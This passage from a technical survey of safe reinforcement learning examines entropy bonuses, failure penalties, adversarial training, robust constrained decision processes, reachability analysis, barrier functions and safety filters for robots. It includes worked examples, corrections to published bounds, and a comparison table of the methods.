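A lower bound is still possible. Let $P(x' \mid x,a)$ be the transition probabilities in training and $\tilde P$ those that the adversary chooses. In episodes of $T$ steps, Eysenbach and Levine allow every $\tilde P$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \sum_{a,x'} \frac{P(x' \mid X_t, a)}{\tilde P(x' \mid X_t, a)} \right] \le B$$

where the average is over trajectories in training. The task reward $r$ has to be positive, and the agent trains on a "pessimistic" reward

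$$\bar r(x,a) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(x,a) + \mathcal{H}(P(\cdot \mid x,a))$$

whose last term is the entropy of the next state. At temperature 1, the return under every allowed $\tilde P$ is then at least

$$T \exp\left( \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \bar r(X_t,A_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid X_t))\right] - B \right)$$

The published theorem omits the $-B$ term and is false without it. A counterexample is a single step with two actions, one possible next state and a reward that is always 1. The dynamics cannot change, so the return is 1, but the published lower bound for the uniform policy is 2. Adding the entropy bonus to the return, as the theorem does, raises it only to 1.69, which is still below the bound. Ashlag and colleagues subtract the budget in their own bound.

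The correction also affects a lemma about the size of the set. Eysenbach and Levine show that $B$ is at least the policy's total entropy, and conclude that a higher temperature makes the set larger. But a larger $B$ lowers the guarantee by at least as much as the entropy raises it. For a fixed budget, a more random policy still has a higher guarantee.

An example with two routes to a goal shows why. In training both routes always succeed. Reaching the goal earns 10, and failing earns 1. (The derivation also works for a reward that depends on the next state.) If the adversary makes the routes fail with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, a budget of $\ln 2.5$ allows

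$$\frac{1}{1-f_1} + \frac{1}{1-f_2} \le 2.5$$

If the agent always takes the first route, the adversary can make that route fail 33 per cent of the time, which gives a return of 7. If the agent picks a route at random, the adversary has to spread its budget over both and can make each fail only 20 per cent of the time, which gives a return of 8.2. The corrected bound guarantees a return of at least 4 for the first policy and 8 for the second.

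The bound counts only trajectories that could have happened in training and weights each by its probability under the disturbance, so it is very low for long episodes. Suppose that a uniformly random action replaces the chosen one in 10 per cent of steps, and that the four actions lead to different states. The agent then reaches the intended next state with probability 0.925 at each step. Over 200 steps, the chance that noise changes nothing is $0.925^{200}$, or about 1 in 6 million. The guarantee shrinks by at least this factor, even for an agent that recovers perfectly from every disturbance.

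The set excludes some ordinary disturbances, however large the budget. In a deterministic simulator, a heavier pendulum rod changes the next state, so the usual one has probability zero under $\tilde P$ and the sum is infinite. A wall across the agent's usual path has the same effect. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with normally distributed noise, the adversary can add a steady push only by also making the dynamics noisier. The theorem does not directly cover observation errors, though Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that it might extend to them with a suitably adapted set.

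Eysenbach and Levine's experiments gave better results than the bound can explain. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, they moved the puck after 20 steps, and only the agent with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger shifts. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole, and only the entropy-regularised agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. When they changed the robots' masses, the method with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two algorithms that train against an adversary. These tests measured reward or task success, and the agents benefited from trying many routes.

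### Rewarding variety in the states visited

Ashlag and colleagues tested a bonus for visiting many different states. The bonus rewards state entropy, $\mathcal{H}(d)$, where $d(x)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $x$. This entropy is highest when the agent visits all states equally.

The same duality holds with states in place of actions. Apart from constants, the worst-case return is the expected return plus $\alpha \mathcal{H}(d)$. The adversary now sees where the agent spends its time across the whole task, and can concentrate its reward reductions in a few related states. With 100 states, a budget of 0.1 and an adversary that lowers the reward in only one state, the largest reduction covered is 0.1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 2.4 at $\alpha = 1$, and 10 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

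For changed dynamics, the theorem again gives only a lower bound, which depends on the ratio between how often the agent visits each state before and after the change. If a wall stops the agent from reaching a state it used to visit, this ratio is infinite, so the theorem does not cover the blocked paths that motivate the method. Adding a bonus for random actions at the same temperature lowers the bound without changing which disturbances the theorem covers, though Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight.

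The evidence for blocked paths is experimental. It includes the grid with a large wall described earlier and a pushing task with a wall between the puck and the goal. In the pushing task, the bonus for state entropy gave substantially more successes than a bonus for random actions. The state entropy bonus also helped more when the goal in the grid was moved to a random place, especially one far from the original. Raising the temperature improved robustness in the pushing task up to a point, after which robustness levelled off.

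State entropy is harder to estimate than the entropy of the policy. The algorithm estimates it from the distances between visited states and their nearest neighbours, and the error shrinks slowly when states have many dimensions. With few trajectories per estimate, the bonus can make behaviour less varied. With only one trajectory, for example, the agent scores best by always taking the longest path to the goal, because no other single path visits as many states. In the pushing task, too few trajectories could make the agent less robust than one with an ordinary entropy bonus. Its performance without disturbances hardly changed, so only a test with disturbances would have revealed the problem.

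Under state constraints, this bonus can also work against safety. On the strip beside a cliff, a bonus for random actions drives the agent away from the edge, but an agent rewarded only for visiting all cells equally would spend as much time in the cell next to the cliff as in any other.

### From return to failure probability

The exact duality has no direct consequence for safety, because changing the rewards doesn't change a fixed policy's trajectories or how often it fails. One can represent a disturbance that causes falls as a loss of reward, but the same disturbance then uses more of the budget when the failure penalty $p$ is larger. If an action newly leads to a fall with probability $q$, its value drops by roughly $qp$. With four actions, $\alpha = 1$ and $B = 1$, the covered loss for a single action is 2.06. This covers a $q of up to 2.3 per cent with a penalty of 90, but only 0.23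 per cent with a penalty of 900.

A guarantee under changed dynamics can say more, provided the return includes the penalty. Suppose that for every allowed disturbance

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - p\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \ge L$$

and that the task return $G$ is never above $G_{\max}$. As in the earlier delivery example, the expected discounted risk is then at most $(G_{\max} - L)/p$. Dividing by $\gamma^N$, as for a risk budget, gives

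$$\mathbb{P}[\text{failure within } N \text{ steps}] \le \frac{G_{\max} - L}{p\,\gamma^N}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $G_{\max}$ is 100. If the guarantee is $L = 60$, the limit on the failure probability over 200 steps is as follows.

| Failure penalty $p$ | Limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 90 | none (the formula exceeds 1) |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 1% |

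The table holds $L$ fixed, but a larger penalty usually lowers $L$ as well. If the worst disturbance makes the policy fail with some probability, the loss in $L$ grows in proportion to $p$, and the limit on the failure probability stops falling. In the example with two routes, a guaranteed return of 8 limits the failure probability to $(10-8)/(10-1)$, or 22 per cent. Raising the reward for success from 10 to 1,000 greatly increases the loss from failure but lowers the limit only to 20 per cent, which is how often the disturbed routes actually fail. The limit can reach zero only if the policy can stay safe under every allowed disturbance, as in the robust viability kernel.

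Eysenbach and Levine's theorem is particularly hard to use here because its training reward contains a logarithm, which requires positive rewards. With a failure penalty of 1,000, the designer could make every reward positive by adding 1,001 to each. A single failure in a 200-step episode then lowers the total training reward by only $\ln(1001)/200 = 0.035$, while the entropy bonus with four actions can reach 1.39 at every step.

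Massiani and colleagues trained the pendulum directly on its task reward, so at temperature 1 the theorem's guarantee applies to a different reward, $e^{200r}$. A pendulum held upright receives about $e^{-97}$ per step, while one that passes the 40-degree target on its way down can receive up to 1. The fall itself adds almost nothing to the return and cannot reduce it, because $e^{200r}$ is never negative. The guaranteed return can therefore be higher for falling than for standing.

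Expected return can also hide rare failures. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, at every temperature, an entropy bonus can lower the average return in the worst episodes by any amount. Their construction offers a safe action and a risky one with almost the same expected return. Suppose the safe action always returns 10, while the risky one returns 11 unless it crashes, which happens with probability 1 per cent and returns −90. The risky action's expected return is then 9.99. At $\alpha = 1$, the softmax policy takes the risky action almost half the time and crashes in about 0.5 per cent of episodes. Its average return over the worst 1 per cent of episodes is about −40, compared with 10 for an agent without the bonus.

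In this case the mode policy avoids the crash, because the safe action is slightly more probable. But all these guarantees are for the random policy, and they lose their entropy term if the designer deploys the mode policy instead. In the two-action example, the mode policy always takes the better action, and its worst case of 0.81 is lower than that of choosing uniformly at random. In the two-route example, if the first route is slightly better in training, the mode policy always takes it, and the worst failure probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Deploying the random policy preserves the guarantee, but that policy can still take critical actions when no disturbance occurs.

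The pendulum and hopper agents that withstood action noise always took the mode of their policy's action distribution, so their robustness cannot come from random choices at deployment, which are the source of robustness in the proofs. The viable-action argument is a more plausible explanation because it concerns which states the agent visits, but it does not yet include a proof about noise.

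## Methods that model the disturbance explicitly

A failure penalty and an entropy bonus don't require a description of the disturbance, but there is no proof of how strong a disturbance the trained policy can withstand. A designer who needs that guarantee has to specify what the disturbance can do, and then either train the agent against it or correct the agent's actions before they take effect.

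### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second agent chooses the disturbance and gains whatever the first agent loses. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions in which the adversary disturbs the agent's actions. Let $\mu$ be the adversary's share of control. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\mu$ at each step, like a sudden push. In the noisy version, the system always executes a blend $(1-\mu)a + \mu b$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight.

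With $\mu = 0.1$ in the noisy version, an adversary can reduce the pendulum's strongest inward torque from 2 to 1.6. The motor can then hold the pendulum out to about 19 degrees instead of 24.

In the probabilistic version with deterministic dynamics, the value of a state satisfies

$$V(x) = (1-\mu)\max_a q(x,a) + \mu \min_b q(x,b)$$

where $q(x,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Neither side's best action depends on the other's. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent has a deterministic optimal policy and that it doesn't matter which side commits to its policy first. In the noisy version, the agent may have to act randomly to do as well as possible.

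The minimum in this equation accounts for whether the agent can recover, which an entropy bonus can miss. In the earlier example without rewards, the bonus favoured the terrace, where one action in four is critical, over the platform, where noise must occur twice in a row to cause a failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an adversary that acts 10 per cent of the time, the discounted risk is 0.47 on the terrace and 0.07 at the centre of the platform. Any positive failure penalty therefore makes the agent choose the platform.

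The adversary also causes failures more often than random noise does. On the terrace it causes a failure in 10 per cent of steps, compared with 2.5 per cent for random actions. On the ledge, where two of the four actions are critical, the rates are 10 per cent and 5 per cent. An agent trained against this adversary may give up reward to avoid a danger that would rarely occur.

Tessler and colleagues find the solution by alternating between computing the agent's best response and improving the adversary by one greedy step. With exact values, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by at most $\gamma$. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In simulated robots, the trained policies coped better with abrupt pushes and changed masses, and they also performed better without disturbances. The designer needs to choose only $\mu$, but has to train a second network.

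The guarantee concerns the return, so it limits failures only through a failure penalty, as in the previous section. It also can't rule out failure in most states. In the probabilistic version, the adversary sometimes acts many times in a row, so failure is impossible only in states from which no sequence of actions leads to it.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, let the adversary change the dynamics. They note that earlier adversarial agents often made training unstable and protected only against a narrow range of disturbances. Their adversary can choose any next-state probabilities $P$ whose relative entropy from the training probabilities $\hat P$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The worst expected value has a convenient form:

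$$\min_P \mathbb{E}_P[V] = \max_{\eta > 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\!\left[e^{-\eta V}\right] - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta} \right\}$$

The search over all allowed distributions becomes a search for one number, $\eta$, which a small network predicts for each state. Because the best $\eta$ is at a maximum, a small error in $\eta$ changes the result only in proportion to the square of the error.

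Suppose an action makes the pendulum fall with probability 0.1, and a fallen state is worth 100 less than an upright one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the highest allowed probability of a fall is 0.26, so the agent expects to lose 26 instead of 10. The agent would treat the fall as certain only if $\varepsilon$ were at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

However, a budget of this kind does not allow outcomes that were impossible in the original simulator, so it allows no change if that simulator is deterministic. Kim and Sreenath therefore train on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and give more weight to those in which the current policy does worst. The adversary can still produce only next states that some simulator in the collection produces, so a designer worried about a heavier rod has to include a simulator with one. Kim and Sreenath report that their method outperforms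 other robust algorithms, including under dynamics outside the training range. Like most work on adversarial training, it aims to protect the return and has no failure set.

### A constraint that holds for every model

A robust constrained decision process adds the constraint. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics and asks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\rho] \le d$$

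The policy has to keep the discounted risk $\rho$ within the budget $d$ under every model in the set. The model that gives the lowest return is not necessarily the one that gives the highest risk.

Without the constraint, the agent and the adversary play a game, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains its duality in terms of who moves first. Strong duality means that the agent can guarantee as much by committing first as it would get by responding to the adversary's choice. Handling the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier also requires swapping the order in which the policy and the multiplier are chosen. This swap does not change the optimal value in ordinary constrained decision processes, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove by a two-state counterexample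 that it can change the value when the dynamics are uncertain.

An invented example of the same kind shows why. A machine earns 1 per step while it works. At each working step it can try to cool for one step, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.5 and 1. The machine must spend at least 20 per cent of its discounted time cooling, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step.

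The requirement is hardest to meet if attempts succeed only half the time. The machine then has to make an attempt in 56 per cent of its working steps. But its return is lowest if every attempt succeeds, in which case it works 67 per cent of the time, the highest share it can guarantee.

No multiplier makes this policy optimal. If the designer rewards cooling at a fixed rate, the best policy is either never to cool or to try at every opportunity. The lowest upper bound from any multiplier is 69.5 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 3 percentage points. This differs from the earlier example of a positive risk budget, where the desired policy at least tied with the others at the right penalty.

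*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the geometric reason. The usual duality proof relies on the possible patterns of visits to states and actions forming a convex set, so that a mixture of two patterns is also possible. When each policy faces its own worst model, the set can stop being convex. The gap in the machine example closes if the machine can pick one of its two extreme policies at random at the start and then keep to it. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves strong duality, but for a different set of policies, as Ma and colleagues point out.

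A budget of zero avoids the problem, at least when there are finitely many states and actions and the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action. A finite failure penalty is then enough here too, provided that some policy is safe under every model. The penalised problem has a deterministic optimal policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the worst-case risks of the unsafe ones have a positive minimum. A penalty large enough to outweigh any gain in return at that minimum risk makes every unsafe deterministic policy worse than a safe one.

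*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) still uses multipliers for positive budgets. Its algorithm updates the policy, the adversary's model and the multipliers in turn. Each policy update is a mirror descent step, which balances improvement against the relative entropy from the previous policy. With exact gradients, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ updates, or exponentially if the objective includes an entropy term. With sampled data, it falls as $1/T^{1/3}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data.

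Bossens and Nitanda assume that, for each model, some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, and conclude that there is no duality gap. This conclusion follows for any single fixed model but not for the whole set of models. The machine example meets the assumption, and under any one model the machine could work 80 per cent of the time and cool for the rest. Their algorithm uses the same adversarial model for the return and the constraints, whereas the example has a different worst model for each.

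In Bossens and Nitanda's experiments, a practical version of their algorithm had a significantly higher penalised return than robust versions of two other algorithms, both on average and in the worst case. Penalised return combines reward and violations, so this comparison doesn't show how often each algorithm violated the constraint.

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses no multiplier. It updates the policy to improve the worst-case return while the constraints hold, and otherwise to reduce a violation. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the best feasible policy if the set of models is small enough. In a grid world, it met the worst-case constraint, while a non-robust counterpart could violate it.

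All these methods depend on the designer's set of models. To keep the problem tractable, the set usually lets the dynamics vary independently in each state, which can make the agent too cautious. For example, the set may include a pendulum whose rod is heavy when leaning left and light when leaning right, so the agent prepares for a case that won't occur.

### A separate value function for safety

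Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis separates safety from the task. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the failure set. The safety value is the closest that the agent will ever come to failure if it does its best to stay away. With a disturbance $v$ from a bounded set, it satisfies

$$V_{\text{safe}}(x) = \min\left\{ \ell(x),\; \max_a \min_v V_{\text{safe}}(g(x,a,v)) \right\}$$

With finitely many states, iterating from $V_{\text{safe}} = \ell$ gives the solution, and the states with positive values form the robust kernel. Exchanging the maximum and the minimum lets the agent see the disturbance before it acts, which gives the discriminating kernel.

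The car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop. Its safety value is 144 metres if the wall is 200 metres away and 0.75 metres if the wall is 57 metres away. At 40 metres the car is outside the kernel, so the value is zero.

The safety value depends only on the worst moment, whereas a penalised return is a sum of rewards. Because the safety value involves no task reward, discount factor or penalty, a failure counts in full however late it occurs. A designer can compute this value once and use it with any task. A penalised return has to be learned again for each task, but an agent that maximises it also learns how to do the task.

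A high safety value does not always mean there is room for error. A pendulum at rest at 23 degrees can stay up and remain at least 67 degrees from failure, but at 24 degrees it falls and the value drops to zero. The large value at 23 degrees therefore does not show that a light push would make the pendulum fall. To account for this risk, the designer has to include the push in the calculation. With gusts of up to 0.5, every resting position beyond about 17 degrees has a value of zero.

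Under the conditions of the penalty theorem, a safe value function describes the same safe set as the reachability calculation without a disturbance. As in the shelf example, applying a cutoff to the values recovers the kernel. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that any number between the two sides of the zeroth-order condition works as the cutoff. In discrete time, the cutoff separates the values of viable actions from those of critical ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and failure follows within ten steps of leaving the kernel. With a penalty of 25, every viable action has a value of at least 0 and every critical action has a value below −0.66, so the designer can use 0 as the cutoff.

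With an entropy bonus, a cutoff still exists if the penalty exceeds the threshold in the earlier sufficient condition for the mode policy to be safe. The cutoff is less reliable with neural networks, because a critical action may pass the test if the network overestimates its value.

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a rule for each action. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. At every moment, the action has to satisfy

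$$\dot h + k h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $k$ is a positive constant. The agent can approach the boundary, but more slowly as it gets closer. For the car, take $h$ to be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and let $k = 1$ per second. At 30 metres per second, the rule has no effect when the wall is 200 metres away. It requires braking of at least 4.3 metres per second squared at 70 metres, and 7.8 at 57 metres, close to the car's maximum of 8.

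Massiani and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, subtracting the cutoff from a safe value function gives a control barrier function if the kernel is closed and bounded and the value is smooth inside it, with a nonzero slope at its boundary. Raising the cutoff may not add a safety margin, because the value also includes the task reward. For example, a state may have a high value because the agent briefly collects a reward there, even though it cannot stay.

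Reachability analysis and barrier functions can guarantee that the agent never fails under any disturbance within a known bound. Both need a model of the dynamics, and computing the safe set exactly is as impractical in many dimensions as computing the viability kernel. Designers often choose a smaller safe set by hand, but this is difficult too, because the agent must be able to remain inside it.

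### Filters that correct the agent's actions

A safety filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest action that passes its safety check. The filter can operate during training as well as afterwards, so it can prevent failures while the agent is still learning.

The Dyna-SAuR algorithm of Eisele and colleagues learns such a filter without being given the dynamics. It first trains seven neural networks on recorded data to predict the next state, and treats the model as unreliable where the networks disagree. It then trains the filter entirely inside the model to avoid both failure and these unreliable regions. The agent acts in the real environment with the filter in place, and the new data improve the model. As the reliable region grows, the filter becomes less restrictive.

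The filter itself learns from a failure penalty. It receives 1 for each step that stays safe and within the reliable region, and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for leaving, which is −100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its value therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1 - (1-\gamma)Q}{2}$$

$Q = 0$ implies at least 69 steps on average, and $Q = 99$ implies at least 527. A small additional penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

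In each state, the filter allows only the actions on one side of a single flat boundary in action space. If the action is a single torque, the filter can impose a minimum or a maximum, but it can't represent two separate safe ranges. The method therefore assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, using ten seeds for each. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a target near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR failed at least a hundred times less often during training than the other three algorithms, and at most once per run on the cart task. Its return was the highest among the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to that of PPO with a multiplier on the walking task. A version of the model-based method without a safety mechanism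 had a higher return on both tasks.

These counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The other algorithms that had no access to these data got the same number of uncounted warm-up steps, so the comparison is fair, but a real robot could fall many times in that phase. A walker run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, similar to the 26 hours for PPO with a multiplier. The method has no formal guarantee for the real system. In a check on the cart task, every prediction inside the reliable region had an error below 0.01, but the region grew only slowly in the walker's 17-dimensional state space.

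If a controller that can restore balance already exists, it can take over whenever the agent leaves a chosen safe region. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn without bias from the combined experience of agent and controller, by updating the policy only for actions the policy itself chose. On three simulated robots, this method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO, with an equal or higher final reward. These figures take the recovery controller as given and depend heavily on its quality, since 8.7 per cent of recoveries on the second robot still ended in a fall.

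Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, combine a filter with SAC for a four-legged robot that has to find its way between obstacles. A barrier based only on the robot's current position may allow it to go so fast that it cannot stop. SAFTER therefore predicts what would happen if the robot braked immediately. It checks 120 distance readings at 20 moments over the next four seconds, 2,400 conditions in all, and combines them with conditions on the present, the final state and the motor commands in a soft minimum:

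$$-\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_i e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

Each $c_i$ is the margin by which the robot meets one condition, and $\kappa$ controls how closely the formula approximates the smallest margin. The result never exceeds it, so a positive result means the robot meets every condition. The filter can then calculate the smallest correction directly, in about 2.5 milliseconds instead of the 31 needed to handle the conditions separately.

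During training, the critic evaluates the corrected action, and the actor learns how the filter will change its proposals. On the training maps, the robot succeeded in 99.7 per cent of trials with the filter and 95.1 per cent after Cinun and Hu switched it off, so the policy itself had learned much of the cautious behaviour.

They then tested the robot on obstacle layouts that differed increasingly from those in training. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

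| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change | Real robot, two maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 34 | 21 | 17 | 10 and 0 |
| SAC with a barrier for the current position | 69 | 48 | 34 | 57 and 17 |
| SAC with the same braking test, solved numerically | 99 | 75 | 67 | not tested |
| SAFTER | 99 | 89 | 61 | 73 and 77 |

Predicting the braking manoeuvre made a large difference, but SAFTER still failed in 39 per cent of the trials with the largest change. Cinun and Hu prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe if control is continuous, the robot's motion follows a simplified model and a correction is always available. But the real filter acts ten times a second, detects obstacles only within sensor range, and relies on a separate controller to carry out its commands.

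SAFTER's training reward normally discourages the agent from relying on corrections. Removing this part of the reward raised success from 61 to 76 per cent under the largest change, but lowered it from 99 to 96 per cent under the smallest.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Information needed | Guarantee | Safety during training | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and entropy bonus | A way to recognise failure | Avoids failure without disturbances, for exact solutions with a large enough penalty; no proof for action noise | None | Set by the temperature; the agent may avoid the task |
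| Adversarial training | The adversary's strength, or a range of dynamics | Worst-case return, for exact solutions | None; the adversary can cause more failures | Plans for the worst even if the noise is random |
| Robust constrained process | A set of models and a risk budget | The risk stays within the budget for every model, if the algorithm finds a feasible policy | Usually none | High if the set contains unrealistic combinations |
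| Reachability or barrier function | The dynamics and a bound on the disturbance | No failure within the bound | Yes, when used as a filter | Low for the full robust kernel, higher for a hand-picked set |
| Dyna-SAuR | A way to recognise failure, and initial data | None for the real system | Few failures after the initial data | Falls as the model improves |
| SAFTER | A simple motion model, distance sensors and a braking manoeuvre | No failure in the simplified model | The filter is active, but collisions remain possible | Rejects actions that only swerving could make safe |

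None of the papers in this section compares its method with SAC at a high fixed temperature and a matching failure penalty. Cinun and Hu include plain SAC, but report only one version rather than a range of temperatures and penalties. The comparison is also missing for Dyna-SAuR. These papers also do not compare an action-robust adversary with an entropy bonus under the same noise and at the same loss of return.

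These tests would take little effort on the pendulum, because its safe angles are easy to calculate. A designer could compare an entropy-regularised agent, an agent trained against an adversary and an ordinary agent with a barrier at 17 degrees, after tuning all three to the same noise-free return. The agents could well rank differently under independent noise, a steady push and a worst-case disturbance. Counting every failure from the first training step, including those during initial data collection, would also show how often each method fails while learning to stay safe.
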